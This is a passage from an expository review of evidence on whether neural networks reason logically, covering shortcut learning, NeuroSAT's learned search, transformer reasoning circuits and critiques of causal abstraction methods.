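In training, the researchers always chose $y$ so that the answer was $z$. If $z$ is 2, for example, $z^4$ is 16, which ends in 6. With $y = 6$, the sum ends in 2. The network could therefore ignore the last addition and copy $z$ from its earlier steps. In the test, $y$ no longer had this value. With $z = 2$ and $y = 1$, the right answer is 7, but copying still gives 2.

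Yang and colleagues planted six different clues, each in its own version of the test. In one version, the network's accuracy fell from 100% to 7.0% when the clue stopped working, and 92.7% of its answers were the copied value. In another, the clue was whether the answer stood at an even or odd position in the text. Across the versions, accuracy was at least 99.7% while the clue worked and between 0.3% and 14.7% once it stopped working, when 70% to 99% of the answers still followed the clue.

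One can object, as with Schlegel and colleagues' long proofs, that the right rule and the shortcut fitted the training answers equally well. The objection is weaker here because many of the calculations also contained ordinary additions, which the network had to work out correctly. It could probably add but had learned to copy at the last step.

Yang and colleagues also trained networks that solved each part of an expression in a separate text and passed back only the result. These networks had no access to the clues, and they scored between 86.0% and 99.7% after the clues stopped working. The training problems therefore contained enough information to learn the right rule, but this doesn't show that the networks would avoid a shortcut if they had access to one. An ordinary program also kept track of the separate texts, which removed part of the networks' work.

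A theorem shows why access to the whole text is risky. Suppose training finds the shortest rule that fits the examples, where a rule's length is the number of bits needed to describe it. Let $f$ be a fitting rule that may use the whole text, and let $g$ be the shortest fitting rule that uses only the current part of the problem. If $f$ is shorter than $g$, then $f$ must give a wrong answer to some familiar part when the surrounding text changes. Otherwise, one could apply $f$ to each part on its own and still fit every example, which would contradict the definition of $g$ as the shortest such rule. Real training doesn't always find the shortest rule, so this failure isn't certain to occur.

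Shortcuts can also arise unintentionally. In the training set of these arithmetic word problems, every question was about the last quantity in the chain, the one on which no other quantity depends. Earlier researchers had noticed that the trained networks calculated only the quantities needed for the answer, and took this as a sign of planning, but a network would do the same if it always worked towards the last quantity.

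Puduppully and colleagues tested this by asking about a different quantity in the same text. On problems with 20 operations, the share of correct answers that included unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. When the problems contained more irrelevant facts, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Nearly all the extra steps led towards the original target. The network therefore relied partly on this habit, but more than 90% of its correct answers still had no unnecessary steps, so it was mostly responding to the question.

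### A proof of a new result

All the tests above use problems whose answers the researchers already knew. The OpenAI model's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, described earlier, instead settled an open question with a proof that Lean verified.

The model could not have reached this result from statistical features of past answers. A guess based on what researchers usually assumed would have been wrong, and even a correct guess would have been worth little without a proof. The model also could not have memorised the proof, because none existed yet.

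The model also supplies part of the logic. Lean rejects invalid steps, but someone or something has to propose valid ones that lead towards the goal. If each step offers only six choices, there are about $10^{78}$ sequences of 100 steps, far too many to try at random, so the model must have proposed useful steps much more often than chance would allow. InstructGPT lacked this ability in 2022, when most of its steps were valid but many did not lead towards the goal.

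But the proof doesn't show that the model reasons reliably without a checker, because many failed attempts may have come before it. Suppose a model's attempts at a small part of a proof succeed 1% of the time. In 500 independent attempts, it has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once, and Lean can identify the success by rejecting the failures. Without Lean, 99 of every 100 attempts the model offered would be wrong.

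A model that can refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis could therefore still get some small logic problems wrong when it answers on its own. Lean checks only the text of the proof, so a verified proof also doesn't show what procedure the network used to find it.

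## Looking inside the network for a logical procedure

To find out how a network reaches its answers, researchers examine its activations, the numbers that its layers compute while it works on a problem. One method is probing, in which researchers usually train a simple classifier to predict a fact about the problem from the activations. For example, in a network that solves the problem about Alice, a probe might detect from the vector for "careful" that she is careful, although the problem never states this.

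A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds, because activations usually preserve most of the input, including facts that don't affect the answer.

An intervention tests this directly by changing the activations and checking whether the answer changes. In a common version, activation patching, researchers run the network on two problems and copy some activations from one run into the other. In the original problem about Alice, they could replace the vector for "careful" with the one from the altered problem, where "careful" doesn't follow. If the network works by forward chaining and relies on that vector, it should stop answering that Alice is trusted. If the answer stays the same, the network either doesn't use the information or has another copy of it elsewhere.

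Vompa and Tammet found signs of forward chaining with a probe, which is the weaker kind of evidence. Gray could identify one of the hidden operations from the activations 83% to 85% of the time, but treats this result as only descriptive and relies on changes to the input for evidence of cause and effect.

### A network that learned to search

*Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (Selsam, Lamm and colleagues, 2018) introduced NeuroSAT, the graph-based network mentioned earlier. NeuroSAT keeps a vector of 128 numbers for every clause and every literal (a variable or its negation). In each round, it first updates each clause's vector using messages from the literals in that clause. It then updates each literal's vector using messages from the clauses that contain it and from its negation. After 26 rounds, the network computes a vote for each literal and averages the votes to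 get its answer. Every round uses the same weights, so NeuroSAT can take formulas of any size and run for any number of rounds.

NeuroSAT trained on millions of matched pairs of formulas with 10 to 40 variables, and the only feedback was whether each formula was satisfiable. To make a pair, the generator added random clauses until the formula became unsatisfiable, then flipped the sign of one literal in the last clause to make the formula satisfiable again.

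On new formulas with 40 variables and almost 200 clauses, NeuroSAT correctly classified 96% of the unsatisfiable ones and 73% of the satisfiable ones. If the test consisted of complete pairs, each with one satisfiable and one unsatisfiable formula, then at most 4% + 27% = 31% of pairs contained a mistake, so NeuroSAT got both formulas right in at least 69% of them. Flipping a coin for each formula would get both right in 25% of pairs.

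NeuroSAT's activations suggest how it did this. At first, almost every vote was weakly for "unsatisfiable". On formulas that NeuroSAT eventually classified as satisfiable, the votes then switched within a few rounds to a confident "satisfiable". As they switched, the vectors for the variables and negated variables separated into two clusters. Selsam and colleagues set everything in one cluster to true and everything in the other to false, then tried the reverse. This gave a satisfying assignment for 70% of the satisfiable formulas.

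This is much better evidence than an ordinary probe provides. The clustering method was never given a correct assignment, so it couldn't have learned to solve formulas itself, and a random assignment would almost never satisfy 200 clauses. NeuroSAT must have found the solutions. Selsam and colleagues didn't intervene on the clusters, so they haven't shown directly that the votes depend on them, but it would be a strange coincidence if the votes didn't.

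NeuroSAT also solved more of the larger problems when it ran for longer. Of the satisfiable formulas with 200 variables, it solved under 10% in the number of rounds used in training, and 25% when given four times as many rounds. A network that only measured statistical features would have no obvious reason to improve with more rounds. Selsam and colleagues also took 4,888 solvable problems about small graphs, such as colouring the points so that no two neighbours share a colour, and translated them into formulas. NeuroSAT solved 85% of them in 512 rounds, although it had trained only on random formulas.

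### No solution found, or no solution

NeuroSAT never predicted with high confidence that a formula was unsatisfiable. It answered "unsatisfiable" when it had not found a solution by the last round, and it could not distinguish an unsatisfiable formula from a satisfiable one that needed more rounds. Its 96% accuracy on unsatisfiable formulas therefore doesn't mean it found contradictions in them.

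Selsam and colleagues then trained the same design on formulas in which every contradiction came from one of three small sets of clauses, including the pigeonhole formula with three pigeons and two holes. This version, NeuroUNSAT, scored 100% on new formulas of the same kind, and the variables and negated variables in the contradiction formed their own cluster 98% of the time. But Selsam and colleagues think it had only memorised the three patterns, and they found no evidence that it had learned a general method for proving unsatisfiability. Its procedure was probably less general than the earlier version's, despite its higher score.

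No amount of training lets this design classify every formula correctly. Cardillo, Khyari and Straccia (2025), in *MILP-SAT-GNN*, prove that standard graph networks can't always tell satisfiable from unsatisfiable formulas in a class they call foldable. In the triangle of switches described earlier, each switch has to differ from both of its neighbours, which is impossible. Four switches in a square can meet the same requirement by alternating between on and off. In both formulas, every switch has two neighbours and the same kinds of clauses. NeuroSAT starts every variable and negated variable with the same vector, so they all receive the same messages and stay identical in every round, and it must give both formulas the same answer. Cardillo and colleagues show that random starting vectors can remove this limit, at least for any finite set of formulas.

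Conventional solvers are also still better at finding solutions. In *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026) compared NeuroSAT and a related network, QuerySAT, with two solvers that guess a value for every variable and then repair the guess. They trained NeuroSAT without labels, which worked much better than training with them. The table shows the percentage of solvable formulas with up to 256 variables that each method solved. The threshold is the estimated highest ratio of clauses to variables at which the method usually succeeds on very large 3-SAT formulas. The last column gives the average running time on 3-SAT formulas with 1,024 variables.

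| Method | 3-SAT (%) | 4-SAT (%) | 3-SAT threshold | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT | 84.5 | 47.5 | 3.8 | 14.6 |
| QuerySAT | 92.4 | 66.6 | 4.1 | 134.4 |
| Simulated annealing | 98.8 | 82.6 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Focused Metropolis search | 100.0 | 95.2 | 4.2 | 1.8 |

A low score here doesn't rule out search, because NeuroSAT could be searching inefficiently. The effect of formula size is more informative. Both networks got worse on formulas larger than those in training, even though Skenderi and colleagues let them run for more rounds on larger formulas, while the conventional solvers were about equally reliable at all sizes.

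### Searching a tree from the goal

Transformers are harder to inspect than NeuroSAT because their design doesn't assign a vector to each variable. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studied a very small transformer, with six layers and 1.2 million weights. The input listed the lines of a tree with 16 points, in which each point leads to at most two others, and the network had to write the path from the root to a given end point. If we read each line as a rule "if A then B", the path is a proof. The network found the exact path in 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

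The network worked backwards from the goal. This involves no choices, because only one line leads to each point, whereas someone who starts at the root has to choose a branch at every fork. The network's first layer stored, with each point, the point that leads to it. Each later layer used this information to move one step further up from the goal, so six layers are enough for five steps.

A probe could recover each line from the vector of its lower point almost perfectly after the first layer, but hardly at all before it. Brinkmann and colleagues also tested their account causally. If their account is right, the third layer's attention passes on only which point lies two steps above the goal, so replacing its output with the output from a different tree that has the same point in that position should make no difference. They made such swaps in each layer, and the network kept close to 100%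 of its performance on paths of up to five steps.

On longer paths, the network also worked backwards from other points in the tree, storing these partial paths in the vectors of tokens it no longer needed, such as commas. Overwriting these vectors had no effect on paths of up to four steps and little effect at five, but a significant effect beyond that.

The network also had a shortcut for long paths. Its last two layers favoured any next point that wasn't a dead end. This is often right in a tree with 16 points, because a long path leaves few points for side branches. It would be much less useful in a larger tree with long branches on both sides of each fork. The network had therefore learned both a deductive procedure and a shortcut, which we couldn't tell from its score of 99.7% alone.

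Brinkmann and colleagues analysed only trees whose lines were listed in order from the end points up to the root, although the network had trained on shuffled lists. They report that the network seemed to use similar mechanisms for other orders, with small variations.

### Circuits in larger language models

A circuit is a small set of a network's components that together produce a particular behaviour. Hong and colleagues (2024), in *A Implies B*, looked for such a circuit in three general language models: Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B. A typical problem has two rules, "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", and states that A is true, B is false and D is true. The model must write a short proof that gives the truth value of C. The proof should begin with A, the fact that makes C true, so Hong and colleagues studied how the model chooses this first word.

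They changed the question from C to E, which changes the correct first word of the answer from A to D. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the altered run into the original one, and measured how far this moved the model's preference from A towards D. The heads with a large effect fell into four groups. One group finds the rule the question is about, and another moves this information to the place where the answer begins. A third finds the relevant facts, and the last selects the word to write.

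In Gemma-2-9B, the circuit had 13 heads. Hong and colleagues tested whether these were sufficient by giving every other head its output from the altered question. On a scale where 1 is the model's normal preference for the right word and −1 is an equally strong preference for the wrong one, the model scored 0.94. Leaving out any one of the four groups of heads lowered the score to between −1.11 and 0.17.

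The test shows that the 13 heads do most of the computation that depends on the question, but not that they can solve the problem alone. The original and altered problems contain the same rules and facts, so the other heads could still supply any information that doesn't depend on the question.

The problems were also very simple, with one rule to apply and one to ignore, and the models still made mistakes. On the version with "or", Gemma-2-9B wrote a correct proof about 83% of the time and Mistral-7B about 70%. Hong and colleagues didn't test longer chains. They trained three-layer transformers on the task too, and these solved it almost perfectly but didn't divide the work among separate groups of heads.

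Some newer work covers longer deductions. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies attention heads involved in multi-step deduction and finds that removing them lowers scores much more than removing random heads. The tests included MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects, so these heads may do something more general than deduction. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) covers more kinds of rule than Hong and colleagues did, and reports patterns that hold across chain lengths and model families.

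### A syllogism circuit that works by elimination

In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) found a less logical procedure in GPT-2 Medium, an OpenAI model from 2019. The model read "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and had to rate C as a likelier next word than B. Some early attention heads made B likelier, because B had followed "A are" the first time. Another head then detected that B appeared in both premises and suppressed it, while later heads copied C to the final position. Kim and colleagues describe this as a kind of error correction, unlike how a human expert would apply a rule of inference.

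To find the suppressing head, they replaced the second B with a new letter, which breaks the link between the premises. They then tested the whole circuit by replacing the outputs of heads with their averages. Removing the circuit's heads this way lowered performance, and keeping only those heads restored it. The results were the same when they used numbers instead of letters, or "each" instead of "all".

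The circuit was less reliable with real words. It was enough for arguments with true premises, but not for ones with a false premise, such as "All pilots are people. All people are blond." Changing the first term of an argument shouldn't affect the choice between the other two. With letters, it made no difference on average, but with words it weakened the preference for the right answer. Other heads, probably ones that carry knowledge about the world, seem to interfere, which could be one source of belief bias.

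It also didn't work for every kind of syllogism. Kim and colleagues tested 15 valid forms and found that the circuit was necessary and sufficient for all four on which the model scored at least 60%. The model scored below 50% on eight of the others, and on one of these it ranked the wrong term above the right one 96% of the time.

Even where the circuit works, it probably does not amount to deduction. The test compares the correct term only with the term shared by both premises, which never belongs in the conclusion of a syllogism. A network that always avoided the shared term would score 100% without distinguishing valid arguments from invalid ones. Given "All A are B" and "Some B are C", from which nothing follows about A and C, the circuit would presumably still favour C.

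### Can any network be matched to any algorithm?

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) object in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that even interventions can support almost any account of what a network does. They criticize causal abstraction, which treats a network as implementing an algorithm if changes to the network have the same effects as the corresponding changes to the algorithm.

In one of their tasks, a network receives four items and must decide whether the first two match if and only if the last two match. A natural algorithm first works out whether the first two match. Suppose both pairs match in one input, so the answer is yes, and the first pair doesn't match in another. If we run the algorithm on the first input but use the intermediate result from the second, the answer becomes no. If the network stores the same intermediate result, then replacing the values that store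 it with those from the second input should also change the network's answer to no.

The result may be spread over many activations, so researchers first train a mapping $\phi$ that rearranges a layer's activations and gives the result its own slot. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the activations for the two inputs, the network continues from

$$\phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}(\phi(h_1), \phi(h_2))\big),$$

where "swap" copies the slot from the second input into the first. The score is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree.

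Sutter and colleagues prove that if $\phi$ can be any reversible function, a perfect mapping exists between any network and any algorithm for the task it solves, under fairly weak assumptions. One is that different inputs produce different activations. A sufficiently flexible mapping can then recover the whole input from the activations, run the algorithm itself and put the result in the slot. Another is that, in every layer, each possible answer has some activations that lead to it. After a swap, the mapping can then produce activations that make the rest of the network give the answer the algorithm requires. Because the mapping can do the reasoning itself, a perfect match doesn't show that the network does it. On a set of problems where counting the rules always gives the right answer, even a network that only counted them could be matched to forward chaining.

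In practice too, with flexible mappings, networks with random, untrained weights agreed with the algorithm on more than 80% of swaps in the matching task. In another task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to name Juana as the recipient. Sutter and colleagues found perfect mappings for untrained models and near-perfect ones for small models that never learned this task.

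The usual reply is to restrict the mapping to a linear one. Linear mappings can rotate the activations but can't do much computation, and in the mango task they came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained. Sutter and colleagues accept this restriction when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly. Otherwise a linear mapping could miss a procedure that is there. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case in which a large language model stores such information non-linearly, though small networks sometimes do.

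Linearity is only a partial safeguard. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear mappings can also combine unrelated features into an imitation of the variable researchers are looking for. Researchers can also test the mapping on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their flexible mapping failed, which suggests that it had memorised the training names.

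The objection is weaker against the transformer circuits described above, because Brinkmann, Hong and Kim and their colleagues mostly swapped or removed the outputs of whole attention heads, without training a mapping that could do the reasoning itself. They could still have misinterpreted what each head does, but a flexible mapping can't be the reason.

### From typical problems to unusual ones

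Interventions give direct evidence only about the problems researchers test them on. If one in 10,000 of the problems a generator produces is of a certain kind, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including one. Averages can also hide exceptions. Hong and colleagues' figure of 0.94 could mean that the circuit works slightly less well than the full model on every problem, or that it fails badly on a few.

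Finding a procedure on typical problems doesn't show that the network uses it on unusual ones. Brinkmann and colleagues' network, for example, added a shortcut when the path was too long for its layers to handle. In GPT-2, the circuit found on problems written with letters was no longer enough when the premises were false.

We can be more confident when an unusual problem differs only in ways that can't affect the procedure. For example, NeuroSAT's design ignores the names of variables and the order of clauses, so renaming or reordering them can't make it fail. Knowing the procedure also helps researchers choose which unusual problems to test. Few people would think to compare a triangle of switches with a square without knowing how NeuroSAT passes messages.

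A guarantee for every problem would require a proof based on the weights. Zhang et al. and Pan et al. could give such proofs for their hand-built transformers, up to a stated limit, because they had chosen the weights themselves. The studies of trained networks described here offer no comparable proof.
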